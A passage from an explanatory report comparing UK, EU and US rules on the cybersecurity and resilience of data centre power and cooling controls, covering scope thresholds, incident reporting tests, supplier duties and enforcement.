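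The manufacturer would have to supply goods or services directly to a regulated operator. A maintenance contract with the data centre would count, but a sale through an electrical contractor might not. The manufacturer would also have to rely on information systems to provide those goods or services, as a company with a remote monitoring service clearly does. Ofcom would then have to conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the data centres, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the UK's economy or daily life.

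This last condition would rule out most vendors. Losing one 2 MW site would rarely have a national effect, but a hacked monitoring service could if it switched off UPS units at 40 sites at once. Ofcom would also have to consider whether operators could get the product or service elsewhere. They often can't do this for power and cooling controls, at least not quickly, because only the manufacturer has the software and passwords.

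Even then, Ofcom would have to consider whether the operators' own duties, or another regulator, could deal with the risk, consult other regulators, and give the supplier a chance to object. Designation is therefore likely to be rare. The test concerns incidents in the systems the supplier uses to provide its goods or services, such as a server that sends out updates, so it does not obviously cover a design flaw in the controller itself when there has been no incident at the manufacturer.

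Lord Ravensdale proposed an amendment to restrict the power further. It would have stopped regulators from designating a supplier solely because it served one operator, and required them to assess systemic risk, meaning the chance that one failure would spread across services or sectors. This would have protected small firms from regulation they could not afford, but also made it harder to designate the sole controls supplier to one very large campus.

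A vendor that manages equipment remotely might also come into scope as a managed service provider. The Bill would regulate medium and large providers, which look after customers' "information technology systems" by connecting to them. It is debatable whether a building management system counts as such a system. If it does, the Information Commission would regulate the vendor for that service, and Ofcom could not designate the vendor as a critical supplier for the same work.

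Designation as a critical supplier could also give a vendor some protection. When warning other companies about an incident, Ofcom and the NCSC would not be allowed to include anything that might prejudice the commercial interests of a regulated organisation, a category that includes critical suppliers. Naming a faulty controller might well harm its manufacturer's sales, so officials could find it harder to name the product once they had designated the manufacturer.

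### The August 2026 vendor measures

In August 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, tabled amendments about suppliers that could threaten national security. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, described them as including a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. As tabled, the amendments would also let a minister forbid an operator to use a vendor's products, or require it to remove, disable or modify equipment it had already installed.

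The minister could give a direction only if they considered it necessary and its requirements proportionate. The direction would name the vendor and the products, and give the operator a reasonable period to comply. The minister would normally consult the vendor and the operator first but, if national security required it, could skip the consultation, withhold the reasons and order the operator to keep the direction secret.

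A separate power would let ministers set up a mandatory scheme for specified operators to refer certain transactions for a decision. Ministers' rules would determine whether operators had to do this before or after signing, and could select transactions by value, by vendor, or by how critical the purchase was to the service.

For data centres, these measures could affect the choice of UPS units, battery systems and cooling controls years before anyone found a flaw in them. Replacing the equipment later would be expensive, since a large site may have hundreds of UPS modules. The powers would not help with carelessly written software from a trusted vendor, because they depend on a risk to national security. They also place the duty on the operator that uses the equipment, not its manufacturer.

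### Large load controllers

The Bill also creates a category called "large load controller", meaning a company that sends signals to equipment to change how much electricity it takes or supplies. The equipment must be of a listed type: electric vehicles, their charge points, electric heating appliances, battery storage systems or virtual power plants, which are groups of small devices managed together. The name is misleading here because the electricity industry often uses "large load" to mean a big consumer such as a data centre.

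The threshold is 300 MW of potential control, calculated by adding the maximum flow into the equipment to the maximum flow out of it. An organisation controlling batteries that could charge at 150 MW and discharge at 150 MW would reach the threshold. A data centre that only draws 300 MW would not qualify, because servers and chillers are not on the Bill's list of equipment.

If a data centre lets an outside company use its batteries to help balance the grid, that company might be a load controller. A data centre campus with very large batteries of its own could conceivably qualify too. One of Lloyd's August amendments would limit the category to companies that do something to balance or stabilise the electricity system. That would exclude an operator that kept its batteries only for emergencies, however large they were.

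### What has to wait for secondary legislation

After Royal Assent, data centres would have no new duties over their controls until ministers made regulations to bring the data centre provisions into force. The factsheet gives no date for those regulations. The government also intends to consult on the detail, including what makes an incident significant and any further information that operators must register.

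Other regulations could set out the security duties more precisely. The government mentions requirements to strengthen "physical and cyber resilience", which might cover some of the mechanical failures that the basic duty seems to miss. A statutory code of practice would guide Ofcom's assessments. The clauses on critical suppliers allow suppliers to be designated but contain no security duties, so ministers would have to write those too. As tabled, the vendor powers would apply only to organisations that ministers had specified in regulations, normally with the approval of both Houses. Further rules on AI cyber incidents will follow a government amendment of 19 October, described in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

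The thresholds may also change, because the government wants to adjust the scope as technology and the market develop. A company already above the thresholds when the provisions come into force would have three months from that day to register.

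## What does the EU's NIS2 directive require of data centre power and cooling?

Much of what the UK Bill would introduce is already in force in the EU. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022 and gave member states until 17 October 2024 to turn it into national law, so an operator's duties come largely from the law of the country that regulates it. For data centres, though, the European Commission has added a regulation that applies directly to companies and covers electricity and air conditioning in much more detail than the Bill does.

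### Which data centres NIS2 covers

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), lists data centre service providers under digital infrastructure, alongside cloud companies and internet exchange points. It defines a data centre service to include the buildings that house, connect and run IT equipment, and "all the facilities and infrastructures for power distribution and environmental control". Switchgear and chillers are therefore part of the regulated service. Their controllers are network and information systems, because NIS2 defines that term in almost the same words as the UK's NIS Regulations, which come from an earlier EU directive.

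"Power distribution" may not include generating power. This matters little for standby generators, because the Commission's regulation deals with emergency supply. If a separate company runs gas turbines beside a data centre, that company may have its own NIS2 duties, because the directive also lists electricity producers.

One of the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, whatever their size. The UK Bill would cover such sites from 10 MW. The NIS2 exclusion only stops the owner from counting as a data centre provider, so an owner in another listed sector must still protect all the information systems it uses for its operations. For example, a large hospital must protect the cooling controls in its own server room, but a film studio with a much bigger server room does not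 have to.

The exclusion is also hard to apply to corporate groups that put their data centres in a separate subsidiary. NIS2 defines an entity as a single legal person, so a subsidiary that runs a data centre for its parent is arguably not serving its own purposes. On that reading, the subsidiary is a data centre provider even though its parent is its only customer.

NIS2 covers medium and large companies, whatever the capacity of their data centres. Under the EU's standard definitions, a company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 or more staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. These figures usually include the rest of the group the company belongs to. The financial thresholds matter because a data centre can earn a lot with very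 few people on site.

This produces quite different results from the UK's megawatt test. An independent firm with 15 staff, a turnover of €9 million and a 4 MW data centre would come under the UK Bill but normally not NIS2. A company with 1,000 staff that rents out racks in a 300 kW room would come under NIS2 but not the UK Bill. Under NIS2, governments must also include smaller providers in some cases, such as when a provider is the only one of its kind in the country or its failure could seriously affect public safety.

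Large data centre providers are "essential entities" and medium-sized ones are normally "important entities". Both have the same duties to manage risks and report incidents. They differ in how closely the regulator supervises them and how much it can fine them.

### Which country regulates the operator

A data centre's regulator may be in another country, because jurisdiction under NIS2 does not depend on where the systems are located. The directive gives jurisdiction over a data centre or cloud provider to a single member state, the one where the company mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If that is unclear, or if the company takes those decisions outside the EU, jurisdiction goes to the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the one where it has the most employees. A provider with no base in the EU must appoint a representative in a member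 state where it offers services, and that state then has jurisdiction.

Suppose an operator has data centres in Spain, Poland and Sweden and makes its security decisions in Dublin. Ireland would supervise the cooling controls at all three. The Irish regulator could ask its Spanish counterpart to inspect a plant room in Madrid, and the Spanish authority could refuse only on limited grounds. But the Spanish authority apparently could not open a NIS2 case on its own initiative, even if the plant room served half the businesses in the city. A single regulator makes sense for cloud software that runs in many countries at once, but is a poor fit for cooling equipment that stays in one place.

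The registers do not help much because, as in the UK Bill, data centre providers do not have to report where their data centres are or how much power they use. They have to submit their name, contact details, legal establishments, internet addresses and the countries they serve, and national authorities pass most of this to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### The duty to manage risks

The main security duty, in Article 21, begins much like the UK's. Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the information systems they use for their operations or services, taking account of the state of the art, relevant standards and cost. The article lists ten minimum measures, of which the most relevant to building plant are business continuity, supply chain security, secure purchasing and maintenance, and access control.

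Article 21 goes further than the UK duty by requiring an "all-hazards approach" that protects both the systems and their physical environment. The recitals mention fire, flood, power failure, human error and natural phenomena. The UK duty probably would not have required anyone to drain the cooling towers at Aurora. The argument that NIS2 would require it is much stronger, because human error there made the room too hot for the computers to run.

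Article 21 probably covers overheating in a colocation hall even though the servers belong to the tenants, because the operator must also limit the effect of incidents on its customers, and NIS2 defines cooling as part of the service. The argument that the article protects only systems the operator itself uses is therefore weak.

Under Article 20, the company's management body, usually its board, must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and governments must make it possible to hold its members liable for breaches. In the UK, peers had to propose a similar rule as an amendment. This matters for power and cooling because plant risks often stay with the facilities team. If a NIS2 company leaves in place a risk like the badly sited condensers at St Thomas', a director or an accountable manager has to accept it formally, so it is clear who made the decision.

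### What the Commission's regulation adds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns Article 21 into specific requirements for data centre providers, cloud companies and several other kinds of digital business. An annex on "supporting utilities" requires them to prevent interruptions caused by failures of electricity, water, gas, ventilation or air conditioning, among other services. Where appropriate, they must consider redundant supplies, arrange contracts for emergency needs such as generator fuel, and monitor, maintain and test the electricity supply and the temperature and humidity controls.

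The phrase "supporting utilities" seems to fit a company with its own server room better than a colocation operator, for which power and cooling are most of what it sells. The Commission drew on general information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27002, and the same annex applies to search engines and social networks. The regulation doesn't specify a number of spare chillers or a minimum battery time. In the recital on overheating, the Commission says only that data centre providers "could consider" continuous and redundant air conditioning.

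The rules on physical threats are similar. Operators must set minimum and maximum limits for environmental conditions, monitor those conditions, and report readings outside the limits to the people responsible. They must also define security perimeters, control entry, and watch continuously for intruders. The requirements extend to areas housing assets associated with the information systems, which should include a plant room or chiller yard, although the annex mentions neither.

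Some of the more general requirements would have been useful in the failures of recent years:

- Operators must identify single points of failure and regularly test their redundancies. A thorough test could have exposed the fault that both generator controllers at Google's UK site shared.
- Monitoring systems must be redundant, and operators must check their availability independently of the systems being watched. The monitoring at St Thomas' was not independent in this way.
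- Operators must document configuration changes and, depending on the risk, test them before putting them into effect.

The access provisions, which deal with deliberate attacks, require operators to separate their networks from those of third parties, keep systems critical to their operation in secured zones, and limit the scope and duration of suppliers' access. Shared accounts, such as one used by several engineers who look after the same control panel, need a business or operational reason and explicit approval.

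A service provider may connect only after requesting authorisation and only for a set period, such as the length of a maintenance job. Taken literally, this forbids the permanent connections through which some vendors look after UPS units and chillers. An operator could reasonably argue that the rule does not cover a one-way feed of temperatures, because the equipment sends readings out and the vendor never connects in. That argument would not apply to a link through which the vendor can also change settings.

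The regulation allows an operator to decline a security update if the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, which is often true of a controller that is running the cooling, but the operator must record and justify the decision. Where a requirement applies only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", an operator that does not follow it must document why. Since most of the utilities provisions carry this qualification, two operators could comply with the same rule in very different ways. ENISA has published guidance on how to apply the annex.

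### Reporting an incident

Under Article 23 of NIS2, a company must report a significant incident to the national incident response team or the regulator. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, indicating whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. Within a month of that notification, it must send a final report describing the likely root cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on at that point, the company must send a progress report instead, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

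The time limit for reporting starts once the company has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The authority should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the company wants it. Where appropriate, the company must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

Operators have time to trace the cause of a control system failure like the one at Google's UK site before they submit the final report. The UK Bill as introduced did not require a final report.

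### Would an hour without cooling be reportable?

Under the European Commission's regulation, an incident at a data centre provider is significant if the service at one of its data centres is completely unavailable, even for a minute, or if availability is limited for more than an hour. An incident is also significant if a suspected attack compromises data connected with the service, or if someone breaches the site's physical access controls. Cloud companies have a less strict test, under which they need not report complete unavailability until it has lasted more than 30 minutes, and a partial outage counts only if it also affects a minimum number of users.

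Suppose the chillers at a colocation site stop for an hour, but spare units keep the halls within the agreed temperature range and customers lose nothing. NIS2 would class this as a near miss, which the operator may report voluntarily. The UK Bill's "could have had" test is wider and might make the same event reportable.

If the halls overheat, whether the operator must report the incident depends on when the service became limited and when it recovered. On the stricter reading, the service is limited from 14:00, because environmental control is part of its definition. The limitation must last more than one hour to meet the test, so exactly one hour would fall just short. On the more natural reading, the service is limited only while customers don't get the conditions they pay for. If the temperature leaves the agreed range at 14:15 and returns to it at 15:25, the limitation lasts 70 minutes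 and the operator must report it. If the temperature returns to the range at 15:05, the limitation lasts 50 minutes and does not have to be reported under this test.

The Commission explains limited availability in terms of slow response times and missing functions, with image search as an example, which leaves unclear how the term applies to cooling. Still, an operator that loses all its cooling for an hour should expect to report the incident, because halls take time to cool down after the chillers restart and the disruption usually outlasts the fault. If the heat forces the operator to shut down the whole data centre, the incident is reportable however long the shutdown lasts.

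Two further tests could make even a shorter failure reportable. Under the first, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, direct losses above €500,000 or 5% of the operator's annual turnover, whichever is lower. For any company with a turnover above €10 million, the limit is €500,000. Compensation to customers, overtime, replacement equipment and lost revenue all count, so a 40-minute cooling failure in a hall of expensive hardware could be enough. The second test covers repeated failures. If a controller fault recurs within six months and the combined losses pass the limit, the operator must report the failures as one incident.

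An operator must also report suspected malicious access to its systems if that access could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder has not yet done anything. The Commission gives the example of an attacker who gets into a system and waits. An operator that found such an intruder in its building management system would have to report it even if the chillers were still running normally.

The Dutch cooling failure of July 2026 would very probably have met the one-hour test, since the hall was still overheating two hours after the voltage drop. The company that ran the building would have had to report as a data centre provider, and Google might have had to report separately as a cloud provider, possibly to an authority in another country. The exemption for scheduled maintenance would not have applied because the outage was unplanned, even if the construction work that had put the backup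 cooling out of service was planned.

### Inspections and fines

Regulators can carry out random checks, regular security audits and site inspections at essential entities without any sign that the company is not complying. They supervise important entities only after receiving evidence or another indication of non-compliance. A medium-sized colocation company could therefore neglect its chiller controllers for years without a visit, provided nothing failed and nobody complained. Regulators can inspect either kind of company, demand evidence and order repairs by a deadline.

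The directive requires member states to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. In both cases, the percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million. These figures are lower than the £17 million or 4% in the UK Bill as introduced, but member states may set higher maximums.

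If an essential entity ignores an order, regulators can appoint an officer to monitor its compliance. If it then misses a final deadline, they can suspend a certification or authorisation for the service, or ask a court or other competent body to ban its chief executive from management until it complies. Few operators would let a dispute about generator testing go that far, and the directive's recitals describe suspensions and bans as a last resort.

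### Why the EU's physical protection law mostly leaves data centres alone

On the same day as NIS2, the EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers threats beyond cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Governments identify critical entities in 11 sectors, and most of those entities must assess their risks, take protective measures and report disruptions. Digital infrastructure is one of the sectors, so the directive might seem to be where rules on fences and flood barriers at data centres belong.

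The main duties that the Critical Entities Resilience Directive places on companies do not apply to digital infrastructure, and neither do its supervision and enforcement chapters. According to NIS2's recitals, these companies depend essentially on information systems, so the cybersecurity rules should also fully cover the physical security of those systems. This spares operators a second set of inspectors and a second incident report. It also means that cybersecurity authorities have to judge whether a substation is safe from flooding, although their staff may know far less about flood protection than about network security.

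A government can still name a data centre provider as a critical entity. The main consequence is that NIS2 then treats the provider as essential whatever its size, which is useful for covering a small company with an important building. Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* reports that in May 2026 the Commission took Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden to court for failing to put the resilience directive into national law. The delay matters less for data centres than for most other sectors, because the missing laws would have imposed few of the directive's duties on them.

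### How Germany goes further

NIS2 sets minimum standards, and a member state may add its own. Germany does so with a power threshold that predates NIS2. Its critical infrastructure ordinance treated a data centre serving outside customers as a critical facility once its contracted power reached 5 MW. The government lowered the threshold to 3.5 MW from 2022.

Germany's NIS2 law, in force since 6 December 2025, keeps critical facilities as a category on top of the directive's two classes. The operator of such a facility counts as "particularly important", the German term for essential, however small the company is. It must use attack-detection systems and prove to the Federal Office for Information Security every three years that it complies. The 15-person firm with the 4 MW data centre would fall into the strictest class if it were German and had sold all its capacity, because the threshold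 is 3.5 MW. Germany considers the size of both the company and the data centre, which closes one of the gaps in NIS2's approach, but its threshold is three and a half times the UK Bill's 1 MW.

A separate statute, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz (roughly, "critical infrastructure umbrella act"), puts the resilience directive into German law. It largely follows the EU's division between resilience and cybersecurity law, so a German data centre's duties to protect its plant against fire or sabotage come mainly from the cybersecurity law.

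### Late national laws and pending amendments

The European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the October 2024 deadline. By July 2026, only Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands had not notified it of complete national laws, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. The Commission took the four to the EU's Court of Justice on 8 July and, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*, asked for a lump sum and daily penalties against each.

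These four countries matter to data centres because they include three of Europe's largest data centre markets, Dublin, Paris and Amsterdam, and because several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. A company falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it takes its security decisions, so a gap in Irish law can affect data centres across the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reported that the Irish legislation was still a draft bill at the time of the referral.

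A government cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the directive is in national law. The Commission's regulation on data centres applies directly in every member state, but a regulator's NIS2 powers to inspect and fine come from national law. In July 2026, an operator under Irish jurisdiction was therefore subject to detailed air conditioning requirements, but probably no authority could fine it under NIS2 for ignoring them. The cooling failure in the Netherlands happened one week after the Commission took the Dutch government to court.

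The rules may also change, as the Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 in January 2026. The Commission says these would simplify the rules on jurisdiction, streamline the collection of data on ransomware and give ENISA a larger role in coordinating the supervision of companies that operate across borders. ENISA's larger role could help when a data centre's regulator is in another country. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) would add digital identity wallets and submarine data cables to the digital infrastructure list and leave the data centre entry unchanged. It would also exclude electricity producers with no more than 1 MW of generating capacity, such as a company with a few solar panels, but not a company running gas turbines for a large data centre. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an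 equal say in deciding on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026).

Another proposal would create a single entry point for incident reports under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and its rules for financial firms, according to the law firm Linklaters. It is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the part that amends the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their position on the proposal. A final law also needs the Parliament's agreement.

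### What equipment makers must do under the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 places security duties on the operator, who can't rewrite the software in a UPS. The EU regulates the manufacturer through a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. That would include a networked chiller controller, a power meter or a UPS with a management card, but not an isolated electromechanical relay.

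The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. It may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must normally supply it with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. It must also handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that reflects how long customers are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Cooling controllers often run for a decade or more, so their manufacturers should find it hard to justify only five years of support. The law also covers a manufacturer's own cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

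Manufacturers of most industrial controllers can assess their own compliance. The Act reserves stricter procedures for listed product types such as firewalls and operating systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The UK Bill has no equivalent.

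Data centre operators will benefit from the Act slowly. Its reporting duties cover products already on the market, but its design requirements do not apply to equipment sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it. Identical spare parts made to the original specification are also exempt, so an operator can keep repairing an old UPS with old electronics. In the meantime, the European Commission expects operators to take the Act's requirements into account when they set security conditions for new equipment.

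## What applies in the United States, where data centres are not a separate critical sector?

The United States has no counterpart to NIS2 or the UK Bill. No federal law requires data centre operators in general to secure the computers that run their power and cooling, although most of the largest AI campuses are there. Some operators have duties because of something else they do, such as selling services to the government, listing shares on a stock exchange or owning a power plant. These duties don't always cover a data centre's power and cooling controls.

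### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents divide it into sectors, and the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22; Biden, 2024) kept the 16 that the Obama administration had set in 2013. Each sector has a lead agency, officially a Sector Risk Management Agency. Congress wrote these agencies' role into law in the defence authorisation act for 2021 (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2023).

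Data centres belong mainly to the information technology sector, which CISA leads. Some could also be placed in another sector. A bank's own data centre is part of financial services, and a building where telecoms networks meet is part of communications. A colocation building with banks, hospitals and telecoms companies as tenants does not fit neatly into any one sector.

A lead agency shares warnings, organises exercises and helps companies assess their risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes these agencies as non-regulatory. Where a sector has binding security rules, they come from a separate law, and often from a separate regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nuclear plants. The information technology sector has no equivalent law or regulator, so a colocation company can decline if CISA offers to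 look for weaknesses in its building management system.

NSM-22 also required CISA to keep an unpublished list of "systemically important entities", whose failure could do the most damage nationally. Officials use the list to decide where to direct federal help, much as the UK uses its database of critical assets, and companies on it have no extra security duties.

### Has the 2024 memorandum been replaced?

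The Biden administration conceded in NSM-22 that voluntary measures had not worked well enough and called for mandatory minimum requirements. But a presidential memorandum directs federal agencies and can't by itself bind private companies, so agencies would have had to use existing powers or ask Congress for new ones. No general requirements for data centres followed.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* cited media reports that a new framework was under active consideration, with no details of the reforms. It also described an administration proposal to transfer core functions to the states, which Congress could ratify or reject in favour of the older partnership with industry. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*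 still treated NSM-22 as the governing framework, and the memorandum appears to remain in force.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which has a similar name and dates from the same month, causes some confusion. It rescinded a different Biden memorandum, NSM-8, and set new cybersecurity requirements for national security systems, which the government uses for military, intelligence and similar work.

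The partnership with industry has weakened even though the memorandum survives. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the advisory council that let companies and officials discuss vulnerabilities in confidence. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September 2026 that CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry. CISA's hundreds of vacancies limit its capacity to advise operators about cooling systems.

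### Should data centres become a sector of their own?

A House of Representatives subcommittee considered making data centres a separate critical sector on 29 April 2026. The previous month, according to CyberScoop, Iranian drones had targeted two Amazon data centres in response to the American and Israeli bombing of Iran. According to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Representative Andy Ogles complained that it was unclear which agency should understand the risk to data centres, coordinate with industry or lead the response to an attack. Some witnesses favoured a separate sector.

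The American Security Project, a think tank, similarly argues that "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep running through attacks and accidents, now matters to the whole country, and that no federal agency is responsible for it. The second claim is somewhat overstated, because CISA already leads the sector to which most data centres belong. However, no agency has data centres as its specific job, and CISA has to divide its attention between them and software companies, equipment makers and many others.

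In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware, with CISA as lead agency, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that other critical sectors already depend on AI and that one attack could affect several industries at once. It also expects designation to give the sector access to federal resources. The choice of lead agency could be contentious because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

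The proposed data centre sector would include buildings that store payroll records, while the proposed AI sector would include chip designers that own no large data centres. Either would overlap with the information technology sector. A cloud company could then have to deal with two lead agencies about the same building, which is the kind of confusion Ogles wanted to end.

An industry also does not need its own sector to share warnings. Space is not one of the 16 sectors either, but it has the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which Visner (2026) described to the subcommittee. Its industry and academic members provide most of its funding, and it has had a watch centre in Colorado Springs since 2023. Data centre companies could fund a similar organisation without waiting for the President.

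MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that every witness agreed when a congressman asked whether the United States should copy the UK's designations. The UK's experience is a weak argument for doing so to improve plant security, because operators still had no new duty more than two years after the announcement. An American designation would probably not oblige operators to make security changes either, such as replacing the default password on a cooling controller, but it could settle who the contact is in an emergency, which would be useful after a drone strike.

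The President could add a critical sector without new legislation, but binding duties would normally need an act of Congress. The U.S. Congress' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), a bill on data centre security, was before the House from 7 May. Its stated aims include protecting the communities around data centres.

### Reporting attacks under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, comes closest to a general federal duty. A covered company will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

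These duties have not started because they depend on an unfinished CISA rule. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

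The 2024 proposal would cover most companies in a critical sector that exceed the small-business size limit. For providers of computing infrastructure, that limit is usually $40 million in annual receipts, so the larger colocation and cloud companies would be covered. CISA also proposed to include manufacturers and integrators of operational technology (OT) regardless of size. A small firm that programs chiller controllers might therefore have to report an attack on itself even when its data centre customer would not have to report one.

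The proposal clearly covers power and cooling controls, because its definition of an information system includes industrial control systems, SCADA and programmable logic controllers. If an intruder shut down the chillers through the building management system and the halls overheated, the operator would have to report it. CIRCIA concerns events that happen "without lawful authority", so configuration errors such as the mistake in the generator program at Google's UK site would probably not be reportable, and nor would the badly drained cooling towers at Aurora. The UK Bill and NIS2 have wider tests.

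The final rule may be narrower. According to Mascellino, many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer companies. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked for signs of changes to the rule in the public meetings that CISA held in June. But no version of the rule can make CIRCIA require security measures. A company that leaves its cooling controls exposed to the internet complies with CIRCIA as long as it reports the resulting attack on time. If it doesn't report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

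### Selling to the government

Federal agencies must protect their own information systems and those that contractors run for them. They choose safeguards from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Cloud companies that sell to agencies generally need authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, which has traditionally assessed them against selected safeguards from the same catalogue.

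One family of controls in the catalogue, labelled PE for "physical and environmental protection", covers the plant in some detail:

- PE-9 protects power equipment and cabling from damage.
- PE-11 requires an uninterruptible supply that lasts long enough for an orderly shutdown or a switch to longer-term power.
- PE-13 covers fire detection and suppression.
- PE-14 requires the organisation to keep temperature and humidity within set limits and to monitor them.
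- PE-15 deals with leaks and requires shutoff valves that staff can reach.

Agencies' baseline controls include PE-14 for systems at every level of sensitivity, but PE-9 and PE-11 only for those at the middle level and above.

These controls specify the conditions that the servers need, but cover little of the security of the computers that maintain them. A cloud provider that keeps its hall at a steady 24°C can satisfy PE-14 even if its chiller controller still has its factory password. The catalogue has other controls on passwords, remote maintenance and software updates, but they apply to the chiller controller only if it is inside the "authorisation boundary", the set of components that the agency or FedRAMP assesses as one system. A provider can draw that boundary around its servers and network and leave out the building management system. NIST's separate guide to OT security, SP 800-82,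 covers building automation and adapts the catalogue to it, but an agency has to choose to use the guide.

In a colocation building, the cloud provider usually relies on the landlord for the physical and environmental protection (PE) controls and shows the assessors the landlord's evidence. The landlord's obligation comes from its contract with the provider. None of these requirements apply to a building with no federal customers.

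The Defense Department is much more direct about building controls. Its design standard, Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-06, covers "facility-related control systems", including those for heating, cooling, electricity and fire protection. The owner of each system rates how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm the mission. The project team uses the ratings to select security controls, identifies those the designer must address and writes them into the construction specifications. The chiller controller at a military data centre therefore gets its own security assessment before installation.

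This is the clearest federal requirement for cooling controls, but it covers few data centres because it applies to the department's own construction and renovation projects. A commercial operator with a defence customer doesn't have to follow it unless its contract requires it.

Civilian agencies' own data centres also came under the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, which required the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for new sites, including protection against power failures, intruders and natural disasters. In June 2026, the Act was due to expire with no apparent replacement (Udinmwen, 2026, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*).

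### Telling investors, and a rule for exchanges

Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, companies with shares listed in the United States must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must also describe every year how they manage cyber risks and how their boards oversee them.

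The disclosure rule's definitions are broad enough to cover power and cooling systems. A company's information systems include "physical or virtual infrastructure controlled by" its electronic resources, which fits a chiller and its controller well. The Commission also explained that an accident can count as an "unauthorized occurrence", so the rule may cover some control failures that CIRCIA would not.

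The materiality test excludes most incidents. Losing the cooling in one hall for an afternoon could seriously harm a small colocation company but be immaterial to Amazon. CyrusOne, the operator at Aurora, has no listed shares of its own. The rule also only requires companies to inform investors. A company could truthfully report that it had no programme for securing its building controls and still comply without creating one.

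Derivatives exchanges have a stronger duty. Their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, requires them to run a programme of risk analysis and oversight that covers power and environmental controls as well as information security. CME Group is one of these exchanges, but it was only a tenant at Aurora, where the cooling failure stopped its trading. It could meet its duty by checking its landlord's work and having a second site ready, but the regulator had no comparable authority over the firm that drained the cooling towers.

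### Who has to register with NERC

Electricity companies, by contrast, have had mandatory cybersecurity standards for well over a decade, and large data centres are among their biggest customers.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, they bind the "users, owners, and operators" of the bulk power system to the extent each standard provides (FERC, 2026). Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The cybersecurity standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

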